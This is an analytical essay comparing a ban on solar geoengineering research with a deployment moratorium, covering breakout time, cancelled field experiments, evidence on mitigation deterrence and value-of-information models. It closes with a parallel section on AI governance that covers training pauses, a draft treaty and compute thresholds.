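The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign says its proposal would "inhibit further normalization". The proposal's commitment on international institutions suits that aim better than its other four, because a chapter in an IPCC report would do far more to make the technology seem normal than a balloon carrying a kilogram of particles.

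### Technical readiness and breakout time

Research can also make deployment more likely by shortening the breakout time. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A country with a short breakout time can obey a ban for years, then break it before other countries can respond.

Building aircraft and airbases would take up most of the breakout time for stratospheric injection. Smith (2024) estimates that reaching a target level of cooling would take about two decades from a funded decision to begin, because it would require developing and certifying a new aircraft and then building hundreds of them.

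Iris Aero's design could shorten this. The company's founder, John Langford, told SRM360 that he could build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million. Getting the aircraft ready for mass production would take another three years, $1 billion and a larger industrial partner. A fleet of 267, at $20 million each, could deliver roughly a million tonnes a year. At the EU advisers' figure of 8 to 16 million tonnes for 1 °C of cooling, that would cool the planet by about 0.06 to 0.12 °C. Keith thinks a larger programme could still take a couple of decades.

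Reflective estimates that it would also take more than five years from the first large-scale funding to build the ground infrastructure, including bases, for a million tonnes a year.

The table combines these estimates to show how much work would remain if a country broke a moratorium at different stages, assuming it built aircraft and bases at the same time. The times are minimums, and nobody has tested the schedules.

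| What the country already has | What it still needs for a million tonnes a year | Minimum breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Models and laboratory results | Prototypes, preparation for mass production, a fleet and bases | Six years, plus time to build the fleet |
| Working prototypes | Preparation for mass production, a fleet and bases | More than five years |
| A production-ready aircraft and finished bases | A fleet | Time to build the fleet |
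| Existing airliners, used near the poles | Modifications and bases | More than five years |

The EU advisers' moratorium would allow a country or company to complete all the engineering in the first three rows, cutting its breakout time by six years or more. A moratorium that permitted only modelling and laboratory work would keep those years in the breakout time.

In one important case, though, modelling has already shortened the breakout time. Duffey's team tested injection near the poles at about 13 km, an altitude that large jets such as the Boeing 777 can already reach. In three climate models, a tonne of sulphur dioxide released there cooled the planet nearly half as much as a tonne released at 21 km in the subtropics. A tonne released at 15 km, which modified jets might be able to reach, was about 65 per cent as effective. If these results are right, a country could start without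 spending years developing a new aircraft. A ban on outdoor experiments would not have prevented this discovery, because it came from computer models.

Duffey instead concludes that opposing research may leave future governments with only inferior methods, such as low-altitude injection. That method cools the tropics less and needs more material for the same global effect, so its side effects would probably be greater. But McKinnon argues that a well-tested technology could be more dangerous than an untested one in the hands of a ruthless regime, because it would be more likely to work.

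A short breakout time lets a government deploy quickly but gives it no reason to, and few governments could cool the planet substantially whatever the state of research. In *Who could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection*, Smith considers a programme that cools the planet by 1 °C by mid-century. Ten states could meet the technical requirements, but only the United States and China could carry it out alone against strong opposition. Existing airliners would let more countries begin on a small scale, but those countries would still be vulnerable to sanctions and military pressure.

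Small scientific experiments contribute much less to readiness for deployment than aircraft do. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni distinguish experiments that reduce uncertainty in climate models from feasibility tests, such as flying an aircraft to find its maximum altitude. They quote the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, who wrote in 2025 that even small trials might develop technology that somebody else could deploy. That fear is reasonable for feasibility tests, but less so for measurements of how particles react with ozone. Some tests serve both purposes. For example, testing a cloud-brightening nozzle shows what droplet sizes engineers can produce, which modellers also need to know.

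### Three experiments that did not go ahead as planned

British research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which combined modelling and laboratory work with one outdoor trial. In 2011 the engineers planned to float a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. They wanted to test how such a system behaved in the wind, since a much longer hose might one day carry particles to the stratosphere. The trial would have had no effect on the climate.

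The main funder had made the trial conditional on approval by an independent panel, which asked for more work on public engagement and on how others might use the results. Campaign groups called for the trial to be cancelled. The funder postponed it, and in 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, abandoned it. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and concerns about a patent application involving people connected with the project. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

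For a scientific experiment called SCoPEx, a Harvard team wanted to release up to about two kilograms of material, initially calcium carbonate, from a balloon about 20 km up, then fly instruments back through the plume to study the particles and the chemistry around them. The first flight, planned for Kiruna in northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing anything.

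The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting to the flight. They complained that nobody had consulted them and saw the project as a step towards a technology they considered too dangerous. Harvard's independent advisory committee then recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the team never flew the experiment.

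The test at Alameda got furthest. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, an aircraft carrier turned museum, to measure how the particles spread and changed in sea air, not to brighten clouds. City officials ordered a halt in May, and the city's consultants found no measurable risk to health or wildlife. The council still voted unanimously in June not to let the tests resume. Members objected to the lack of notice and had doubts about where the research might lead.

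Erbach concludes from such cancellations that local actors can be important gatekeepers.

### What the cancellations can show

A supporter of research can point out that all three tests stopped, so research does not inevitably lead to larger-scale research, let alone deployment. SPICE had the kind of stage gate that Callies recommends, which requires a project to get approval before each new phase, and it worked before the team had sprayed any water. SCoPEx had an advisory committee that took the objections seriously. Both projects showed the kind of responsiveness that might be missing, according to Andow's version of the slippery slope argument.

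A supporter of non-use can reply that campaigners had to press for two of the decisions, and that the city council discovered the third test only by chance. Scientists and funders might have continued if nobody had complained. Alameda is the weakest evidence that research can be reliably stopped, because the spraying began before the elected council knew about it.

The three cases cannot settle this disagreement, because all of them were cheap, early and small. Lock-in is supposed to get stronger as people invest more, so stopping a balloon in Norfolk is weak evidence about whether a government would stop a programme with a fleet of aircraft and thousands of employees. The decision would also be made by different people, since a city council that can keep a sprayer off a ship in its harbour has no authority over a national programme flying from a military base.

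Stopping an experiment has not stopped the field. Keith's work moved to another university, whose programme later commissioned the aircraft design. Britain dropped one hose test and now funds a larger programme through ARIA, with plans to spray seawater. The cloud-brightening researchers have continued to plan field studies. The cancellations may, however, have changed how people run the research. ARIA's published assessments and independent reviews, for example, would have helped at Alameda.

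### How research might weaken emission cuts

Mitigation deterrence requires a different chain of events. Research would first have to make solar geoengineering look more available or more effective. Somebody who influences emissions would then have to learn of this, believe it, and cut emissions less than they otherwise would have. Research could break this chain at the first step by finding serious side effects. It could even lead to larger emission cuts if people concluded that the climate must be in a terrible state for scientists to consider solar geoengineering.

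In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested whether information about solar geoengineering changes what people do. They gave this information to some of a representative sample of 2,284 Americans and compared them with two control groups. One control group received information about climate change, which matters because any text about the climate might remind people to worry about it.

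The researchers recorded donations to climate charities and clicks on links to climate petitions, and asked about support for a carbon tax and plans to reduce personal emissions. They found no statistically significant sign of moral hazard on any of these measures. An additional test supported the conclusion that any effect was small enough to treat as practically zero.

The sample was large, but not large enough to exclude a modest effect. If the three groups were about equal, each had around 760 people. Comparing two such groups can reliably detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The study could easily have missed a fall of two or three points in support for a carbon tax, which might still matter in a close vote.

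Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used a far larger sample, about 340,000 people on Facebook. They tested whether messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal made people more or less willing to support a large US environmental organisation, compared with ordinary climate messages. They mostly found little or no effect in either direction. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and framings, so the source of a message may matter more than its subject. The large sample makes small effects easier to detect, but responding to a Facebook post takes little commitment.

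Economic games come closer to relations between countries, because each player's choices affect the others. In one game, players invested more in mitigation on average when they could deploy solar geoengineering, perhaps to remove the reason for anyone to use it. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) uses a game in which the technology carries risks. *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) is about how advances in the technology affect mitigation, which is especially relevant to a ban on research because research produces those advances.

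### Governments and energy companies

These experiments are good evidence that a short, balanced explanation does not make ordinary people give up on cutting emissions. They are much weaker evidence about governments and energy companies, whose decisions account for most of the risk that supporters of non-use describe.

Deterrence might happen even if public opinion did not change. An oil company would gain if governments delayed emission cuts, and could promote solar geoengineering without believing in it. A finance minister who wanted to postpone an expensive policy could do the same. Participants in an experiment have no such incentive. Deterrence might also develop over many years, through small changes in targets and budgets, while an online experiment is usually over within an hour.

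Governments also use economic models that the public never sees, so surveys of voters could not detect the models' effect on emission cuts. When a model calculates the cheapest way to limit warming, the result can include slower emission cuts once its designers add cheap cooling as an option. The result depends heavily on how the designers value side effects, the risk of termination shock and the interests of future generations. If they leave these out or give them little weight, replacing emission cuts with cooling will look sensible.

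So far there is little sign that governments are relying on solar geoengineering. Erbach says there is no evidence that the prospect of using it is driving the continued rise in emissions. It has come up in side events at UN climate conferences but has never been on their formal agenda. Emissions also rose for decades while hardly anyone was studying solar geoengineering, so governments and companies did not need it as an excuse for failing to cut them.

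That record is only partly reassuring, because no government can yet order a working system. The prospect of solar geoengineering might weaken emission cuts more as the time needed to deploy it falls and relying on it starts to look realistic. If so, an aircraft ready for mass production would threaten emission cuts more than another decade of climate modelling would.

Better data may never settle the matter. SRM360 points out that the effect on emissions would be hard to measure even in retrospect, because nobody can observe the same world without solar geoengineering. People once feared that attention to climate adaptation would reduce efforts to cut emissions, and it is still unclear whether it did. But researchers could look for more specific signs, such as companies citing solar geoengineering when they lobby against climate laws, or governments citing it when they weaken a target. Supporters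 of a research ban would have a much stronger case if they could document several examples.

A deployment moratorium could itself make governments less likely to weaken emission cuts, since they are less likely to count on a technology they have promised not to use. This would work only if the promise were believable. Continued work on aircraft would make it less believable, and so might a review date that companies treated as a launch date.

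### Which research each mechanism implicates

The table gives a judgement of how far each kind of work could contribute to deployment or to weaker emission cuts.

| Kind of work | Careers and investors | Familiarity | Breakout time | Mitigation deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate modelling and laboratory studies | Weak | Moderate | Usually small, but high-latitude injection is an exception | Depends on the results and how people present them |
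| Economic modelling of solar geoengineering as a policy | Weak | Strong | None | Potentially strong |
| Small scientific experiments outdoors | Weak | Moderate, mainly through publicity | Small | Little evidence |
| Public engineering of aircraft, dispersal systems and bases | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Probably grows as the system nears completion |
| Commercial development | Strongest | Moderate | Strong | Potentially strong, since the company has a product to promote |

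The non-use agreement's ban on outdoor experiments is a poor match for these risks. It would stop small particle measurements, which contribute little to any of the mechanisms, but a company could still design a complete system indoors. The agreement's commitment on public funding suits the risks better, at least if governments apply it to engineering and not to climate science. The EU advisers' moratorium does not restrict this engineering.

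A government worried mainly about breakout time could adopt Gupta and colleagues' idea of restricting specialised aircraft, whoever pays for them, while still permitting climate models and small scientific experiments. Regulators could inspect an aircraft factory much more easily than they could determine a scientist's motives. O'Loughlin and Visioni's distinction between experiments and feasibility tests would be a useful starting point for deciding which experiments to permit.

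Mitigation deterrence is harder to regulate because it may come from a published result or an economic model, and banning those would seriously restrict academic freedom. Funders could instead require economists to show how their recommendations change when deployment fails or stops suddenly. Governments could set emission targets without counting on cooling from solar geoengineering, which would protect those targets whether or not the research continued.

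## What research can show before deployment, and what that is worth

Research that risks encouraging deployment may still be worth doing if governments learn enough from it. Computer models, laboratory studies and small outdoor experiments can each answer some questions about solar geoengineering, but others would stay open until somebody used the technology on a large scale.

### What each kind of research can answer

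Much about stratospheric injection depends on how large the particles grow. Reflective's *Aerosol Size Distribution* describes a recent comparison in which models simulated the same injection at 30° north and south, and particle sizes differed between models by about a factor of two. Particle size affects how much sulphur a programme would need. It also affects how strongly the cloud heats the stratosphere, and that heating changes winds and regional climates.

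Modellers could reduce some of this uncertainty without outdoor work. Reflective's *Expand GeoMIP* counts seven Earth system models in the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, compared with more than 100 in the main international comparison of climate models. With only seven, researchers can't easily tell real uncertainty about the physics from the quirks of individual models.

Agreement between models can mislead too. Eastham, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Key Gaps in Models' Physical Representation of Climate Intervention and Its Impacts*, asked panels of experts what the models represent badly. They recommend checking coarse global models against finer ones that simulate small areas in detail, but say that testing them properly requires observations. Global models still cannot reproduce the details of the particle cloud that Pinatubo left. Scientists could learn more by quickly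 getting instruments into the cloud from the next eruption. But a volcano releases its sulphur in one burst, sometimes with ash or a lot of water, while a deployment programme would inject continuously for years.

Laboratories are most useful for studying chemistry, such as the reactions on particle surfaces that affect ozone. Scientists have learned much about sulphate from past eruptions, but they know little about alternatives such as calcium carbonate. They can measure the reactions in a chamber, but a chamber imitates the stratosphere imperfectly, which is the main scientific argument for outdoor experiments. Eastham and colleagues call for laboratory and small outdoor studies of reaction rates. For particle growth, they call for chamber experiments and only "possibly" small releases.

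Regional rainfall depends on a long chain of effects that runs from particle size through heating and winds to the slow response of the oceans. A small experiment can improve scientists' understanding of the first steps, but they have to rely on models for the rest.

| Question | Modelling | Laboratory work | Small outdoor experiments | What only large-scale use would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
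| Particle size and growth | Range of plausible sizes under different injection plans | Behaviour of candidate materials | First weeks of growth in an aircraft's plume | Growth in a dense cloud that aircraft replenish for years |
| Ozone | Worldwide effect, if the reaction rates are right | Reaction rates in imitation stratospheric air | Reaction rates in real stratospheric air | Combined effect of chemistry, heating and winds |
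| Marine clouds | Regions that might respond | Droplet formation and sprayer design | Response of one patch of cloud | Effects on surrounding clouds and distant weather |
| Regional rainfall | Main source of evidence, though models disagree | Indirect help | Indirect help | The actual change, perhaps after decades |

Scientists know even less about thinning cirrus, the high, wispy clouds that trap heat. Estimates of its effect range from 1.5 °C of cooling to accidental warming. Eastham and colleagues know of no research to find the best particle to use. Laboratory work and observations of natural clouds could show whether the idea is worth testing in an experiment.

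Large-scale use would not answer the remaining questions quickly either. *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* (Kelly, Heutel and colleagues, 2021) models a planner who uses the global temperature to estimate how well a worldwide programme is working. In the model, a small or medium-sized programme slows learning because it brings the change in temperature closer to zero, where it is harder to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather. Only an unrealistically large programme would speed learning up.

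That result depends on the planner having no direct measurement of the change in the Earth's energy balance. Satellites do measure reflected sunlight, so real governments would probably learn faster. Kelly and colleagues also leave laboratory and local experiments out of their model. Still, their result gives governments a reason not to skip the research and rely on learning from a modest deployment.

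### When a small experiment is worth doing

O'Loughlin and Visioni offer a way to judge individual experiments. They start from a risk register, which the climate scientists Douglas MacMartin and Ben Kravitz proposed for stratospheric injection in 2019. The register ranks each uncertainty by how likely scientists are to be wrong about it and how much an error would matter. An experiment deserves priority if it addresses an uncertainty that ranks high on both.

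Besides a good ranking, O'Loughlin and Visioni would also require an experiment to be scientifically rigorous, environmentally safe, useful and transparent. A useful experiment must produce results that modellers will put into their models. Transparency requires the team to consult the affected community and admit that the work is about solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets' balloon launches fail all of these tests except safety.

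They apply the method to three examples:

- Measuring how a new material such as calcium carbonate reacts with the air around it ranks high, because scientists know little about the reactions and serious ozone loss would matter a great deal. The team would still have to explain why a laboratory could not do the job.
- Seeding marine clouds from above, to imitate stratospheric particles falling into them, ranks low. The effect is probably small, and scientists could study it after minor eruptions.
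- Releasing a tonne of sulphur dioxide in the polar stratosphere with three different technical set-ups would rank high if earlier research had shown that the method of release strongly affects how the plume spreads. O’Loughlin and Visioni expect that many people would see this one as a trial for deployment.

Critics doubt that such experiments address the main dangers. In their 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, Pierrehumbert and Mann complained that ARIA had not shown how field trials could answer the important questions about sustained global use. O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that small experiments cannot settle most large-scale questions, but say the critics overlook how experiments improve the models scientists use to study those questions.

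The critics have a point about the third example because it would also show a future deployer which equipment works. The first example is easier to defend because its main result would be an estimate of harm. A funder could therefore ask whether an experiment would change the estimated danger of deployment or mostly affect its cost and practicality.

These criteria cannot show whether the whole field deserves support. O'Loughlin and Visioni say that they take the value of solar geoengineering research for granted.

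### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what someone has to believe to favour research or a ban. Suppose using solar geoengineering has a 0.3 probability of being beneficial, with a gain of 10, and a 0.7 probability of being harmful, with a loss of 20. The numbers are illustrative, and the units could be trillions of dollars or any other measure of welfare.

A government that used the technology without knowing which case was true could expect 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. It would do best not to use the technology, for a value of 0. If research revealed which case was true, the government would use the technology only when it was beneficial, and could expect 0.3 × 10 = 3. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 3 − 0 = 3.

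Now suppose that research also creates a chance *q* that someone will deploy the technology whatever the research finds. The expected value falls to 3(1 − *q*) − 11*q*, or 3 − 14*q*. Research stops being worthwhile when *q* reaches about 0.21.

But a ban on research may not prevent use. If there is a chance *r* that somebody uses the technology uninformed despite the ban, the ban is worth −11*r*, and research is the better choice whenever *q* is below (3 + 11*r*)/14.

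Each number stands for a disputed belief:

- *q* is the strength of the momentum from research to deployment. Supporters of non-use think it is high.
- *r* is the chance of reckless use under a ban, for example by a government that panics after several very hot years. Supporters of research worry about this more. A ban could itself reduce *r* by lengthening the breakout time.
- The probability of 0.3 is how likely the technology is to do more good than harm.
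- The loss of 20 is how bad a harmful deployment would be. If the loss were only 5, research would pay until *q* reached about 0.86.

The example leaves out mitigation deterrence, the possibility that research weakens emission cuts. If the resulting loss exceeded 3, research would not be worthwhile even with no risk of deployment, unless a ban left a risk of uninformed use.

Real research would sometimes give the wrong answer. A single study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, because using the technology would still be expected to do more harm than good after a favourable result. A single study becomes useful only above about 82 per cent accuracy, and at 90 per cent it is worth 1.3. But two independent studies that are each right 80 per cent of the time are worth about 1.4 together if the government goes ahead only when both are favourable.

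The table shows the largest *q* at which research is still better than a ban.

| Chance of uninformed use under a ban (*r*) | Limit on *q* with perfect research | Limit on *q* with research that is right 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Someone who thinks a ban would hold should therefore accept research only if it creates very little momentum, while someone who expects a ban to fail can tolerate much more. A deployment moratorium is meant to keep the benefit of research while keeping *q* low, and it succeeds only if governments would obey it after an unfavourable result.

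### Whether to withhold research from later generations

Economists have studied the same choice more formally. *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) describes three generations. The first decides whether to do the research. The second decides how much to spend on cutting emissions, and can also do the research itself, but too late to guide that spending. The third discovers how severe climate change is and decides whether to use solar geoengineering.

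In this model, research makes deployment more likely. If the second generation learns that the technology is safe, it cuts emissions less, which makes severe climate change more probable and the third generation more likely to need the technology. The second generation cuts emissions more if it learns that the technology is harmful. Research can raise or lower average emission cuts, depending on how effectively extra spending reduces the danger.

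Quaas and colleagues conclude that neither effect is a reason to avoid research. A rational first generation would refuse free research only if two conditions both held, and even then it might accept it.

The first condition is that the generations disagree about how much the future matters. Quaas and colleagues illustrate this with discount rates at which each generation values the next one's welfare at about 55 per cent of its own, but the first generation thinks the second should value the third's at about 97 per cent. The first generation might then prefer to leave the second in ignorance, because people who cannot rely on solar geoengineering have to cut emissions.

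The second condition concerns the response to bad news. If the second generation cut emissions much harder on learning that the technology was harmful, research could reduce the expected damage overall, and the first generation would have no reason to withhold it. Withholding makes sense only if that response is too weak. (In the paper's terms, the "absolute prudence" of expected climate damage must be smaller than its "absolute risk aversion".)

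The first condition is quite realistic. Quaas and colleagues show that a society that averages the wishes of patient and impatient citizens will behave this way, even if each citizen is consistent. The second is much harder to check because it depends on the climate and future technology for cutting emissions.

The model understates the risk of momentum because it assumes that the third generation never uses a technology it knows to be harmful, which amounts to setting *q* to zero in the worked example. It is therefore no answer to McKinnon's worry about lock-in or Andow's about decision-makers who ignore objections. In one variation, however, the second generation does no research and the third is willing to deploy the technology without knowing whether it is harmful. Research by the first generation can then make deployment less likely, particularly if the technology is probably harmful.

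An earlier model gives more support to withholding the technology. In *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013) ask whether one generation should develop the technology for another that may worry less about its side effects. According to Quaas and colleagues' summary, the first generation may refuse to develop it if development is expensive enough and the second generation is strongly biased towards deployment.

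Quaas and colleagues treat research as a way to find out whether a technology is safe, while Goeschl and his co-authors treat it as a way to produce a technology that someone can use. Climate modelling and measurements of ozone chemistry are research of the first kind, and work on aircraft and dispersal systems is research of the second. Governments could accept both papers' results by funding the first kind and restricting the second.

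### What knowledge might be worth in money

Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, estimated what it is worth to learn how effectively solar geoengineering reduces climate damage. They used a version of DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the world economy, in which a single planner chooses emission cuts, carbon removal and solar geoengineering to maximise global welfare. They measured the value of the information by how much better the planner does after learning it.

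Harding and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge about solar geoengineering in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion. Reducing the uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, while a large research programme might cost around $2 billion. Most of the benefit comes from lower climate damage, and less from savings on emission cuts and carbon removal. They say their estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, but even then the benefit would far exceed the cost.

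They also estimated the cost of false beliefs. A planner who wrongly thought the technology worked perfectly, when it left much of the damage in place, would lose about $115 trillion. The opposite mistake would cost about $95 trillion. These are extreme cases in which the planner never discovers the error. The estimates support the campaigners' fear of overconfidence, but also suggest that rejecting a technology that works could be nearly as costly.

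In another comparison, the planner learns the truth in 2050. Overconfidence until then costs up to $1.9 trillion, and a global moratorium on deployment until then costs about $10 trillion. Because the moratorium is on deployment, the result counts against the EU advisers' proposal as well as the non-use agreement.

That result should not carry much weight, because the moratorium looks expensive only if the planner would otherwise deploy before 2050. Harding and colleagues write that the uncertainties are far too large to justify immediate decisions about deployment. Their range of outcomes is also optimistic. Solar geoengineering can reduce global climate damage by 99 per cent in the best of their five cases and by 45 per cent in the worst. The model subtracts some direct costs and side effects and allows for harm in some regions, but in none of its cases does solar geoengineering cause overall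 harm, which has a 0.7 chance in the worked example. The model's planner therefore mostly has to decide how much solar geoengineering to use, rather than whether to use it.

Harding and colleagues also model a single planner with no rivals. They acknowledge that better knowledge might make it easier for one country to deploy alone, and that the resulting conflict could outweigh the benefits. They expect research to remain valuable when governments compete, but they cannot show this with a single-planner model.

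Only part of the $4.5 trillion is at stake in the choice between the two policies, because under the non-use agreement we would lose only the knowledge that small outdoor experiments and public funding would have added. Nobody has estimated the value of that knowledge separately. It might be small if models and studies of volcanic eruptions can supply most of the answers. But the worked example shows that a small improvement in accuracy can matter a great deal if it makes the evidence just strong enough to act on.

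### Whether knowledge addresses the decisive risks

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign objects that these calculations concern the wrong risks. It argues that the decisive risks are "social, political and intergenerational": who would control the Earth's temperature, on whose behalf, and what people could do if it harmed them. It quotes a 2026 UNEP working paper, which concedes that field experiments are "inherently limited in scope" and that models assume stable, globally coordinated deployment. The campaign also argues that helping scientists in poorer countries take part in research would not give those countries a say in whether anyone develops the technology.

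The worked example can include this objection. Suppose research has proved that the technology would benefit the climate, but deployment still has a probability *s* of leading to conflict or abuse, with a loss of 20. Using it would then be worth 10 − 30*s*. If *s* is above one third, nobody should use the technology even though it works, and research that cannot reduce *s* has no value for deciding whether to use it. Research would then be better than a ban only if it made reckless use less likely.

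Whether *s* is that high is a political judgement, and the campaign is right that measuring particles will not settle it. But the campaign's list of decisive risks also includes termination shock and uneven regional effects. These are partly physical, and much of the evidence for them comes from climate models.

Scholars can also study the political risks. Möller and Young (2026) call for such research in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, and UNEP wants models to take more account of human behaviour and politics, according to the summary de Richter reproduced. This work requires no outdoor experiments. It might show how a conflict could start or which agreements would be fragile, but it could not make powerful countries share control.

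Supporters of research, including Parson and colleagues, reply that governments need evidence even to reject the technology. A UNEP foresight report, quoted in Down To Earth's *UNEP Foresight Report*, similarly warns that ignoring the subject could leave decision-makers "ill-prepared and potentially misguided". The UN Scientific Advisory Board supports both precaution and a global review of the evidence.

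The reply is too strong as a general claim. All 54 African countries have backed a non-use agreement without waiting for better experiments, and a government can reject a technology because it distrusts the people who would control it. But the United States and China, the two countries Smith thinks could deploy alone, would give up more. Evidence that deployment would damage their own harvests might persuade them even if an argument about global fairness did not.

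Better evidence could also make agreement harder. As long as nobody knows which countries would lose, every government has some reason to want strict rules. Harding and colleagues mention that less uncertainty could weaken the incentive to cooperate. A country that learned it would benefit from deployment might become less willing to renounce it.

Negotiators would get most of their evidence on who would gain and who would lose from climate models. If the non-use agreement ended public funding for that modelling, as Biermann's reading implies, governments would have to negotiate using results that foundations and companies had paid for.

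## Limits on AI training and limits on AI release

Governments that regulate AI also choose between limiting training and limiting release. A limit on training would stop a company from producing a dangerous model at all, while a limit on release would only restrict who could use it. Most current law applies at release, but the most ambitious proposals would limit training.

### Seven steps from plan to published weights

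An AI model can pass through seven steps:

1. **Planning a training run.** The developer decides how large the model will be, collects data and reserves computer chips.
2. **Training.** In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and the training program rewards good results.
3. **Testing.** Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave.
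4. **Internal use.** The developer's own staff work with the model, often to write code or to help build the next one.
5. **Release to selected users.**
6. **General release.** Anyone can use the model, but it still runs on computers that the developer controls.
7. **Publication of the weights.** Anyone can download the numbers that training produced, run the model and modify it.

The order varies, because developers test half-trained models, and many never publish weights.

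A solar geoengineering team that had finished a ten-tonne sulphur release would still be years away from a fleet of aircraft, but a company that has finished training an AI model could release it the same day. A moratorium on release therefore leaves almost no time between a decision to break it and the release itself, while a limit on training leaves at least the weeks or months that a training run takes. Publishing the weights is the only step that a developer cannot reverse, since it can switch off its own servers but cannot recall other people's copies.

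### Calls to stop training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

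No major laboratory paused training in response to the letter. Musk announced an AI company of his own in July 2023, and Google released Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, that December. The letter included no method for telling whether a model still in training would turn out more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but not to pause them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

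The same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who soon numbered more than 100,000, want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. These conditions resemble the EU ethics group's demand for proof and a collective decision before anyone deploys solar geoengineering. But the ban would apply earlier, because a company could break it by training a model that it never released. It would be hard to enforce, since nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence.

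The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, has drafted a treaty with a limit that inspectors could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would track AI chips from the few companies that make them, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. People could keep using today's safe applications.

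The draft would also restrict research into algorithms, because a better algorithm can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. That goes further than the solar geoengineering non-use agreement, which leaves theory and computer modelling lawful. Duffey's work on injection near the poles shows why the drafters might want such a rule, since computer modelling showed that a country would need less equipment. But governments would find it much harder to enforce limits on algorithm research than to count chips.

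### How a computation threshold works

A computation threshold counts the additions and multiplications that go into training, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. Anyone who knows the plan can estimate the total before training starts:

1. Count the model's weights, for example 200 billion. (Many recent models use only some of their weights at a time, and only those count.)
2. Count the tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text, for example 20 trillion.
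3. Multiply the two numbers together, then by six. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out a correction.
4. Add the operations for reinforcement learning and any other later training.

Without the last step, the example comes to 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

An inspector could also estimate the total from the chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in three days and finish the example's pretraining in about 70 days.

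*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. The table lists those thresholds alongside the ones in law.

| Rule | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban, with monitoring from 10²² |
| Another treaty proposal | 10²⁵ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties for the developer |
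| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish and report |
| Two further treaty proposals | 10²⁷ | Ban, with licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵ |

The loosest bans permit a thousand times more computation than the strictest. However, the two proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ operations would also cap the speed of computation, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other at 10²⁰. A cheating developer would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ operations at the higher speed and more than three years at the lower. A speed cap gives governments a minimum breakout time, provided that they know where the chips are.

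### Why the thresholds slip

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the Claude developer Anthropic, wrote that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

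Most of these models therefore fall below the thresholds in California and New York. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, would be at half the American threshold but five times the European one. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that Anthropic's wording is consistent with its largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If one did, Anthropic would count as a frontier developer in California, but the law would still not require it to publish a report when it releases a model below the threshold.

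Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the number of training operations needed to reach the same level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. A compute threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering the same abilities, and each cut would subject more universities and small companies to the rule. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

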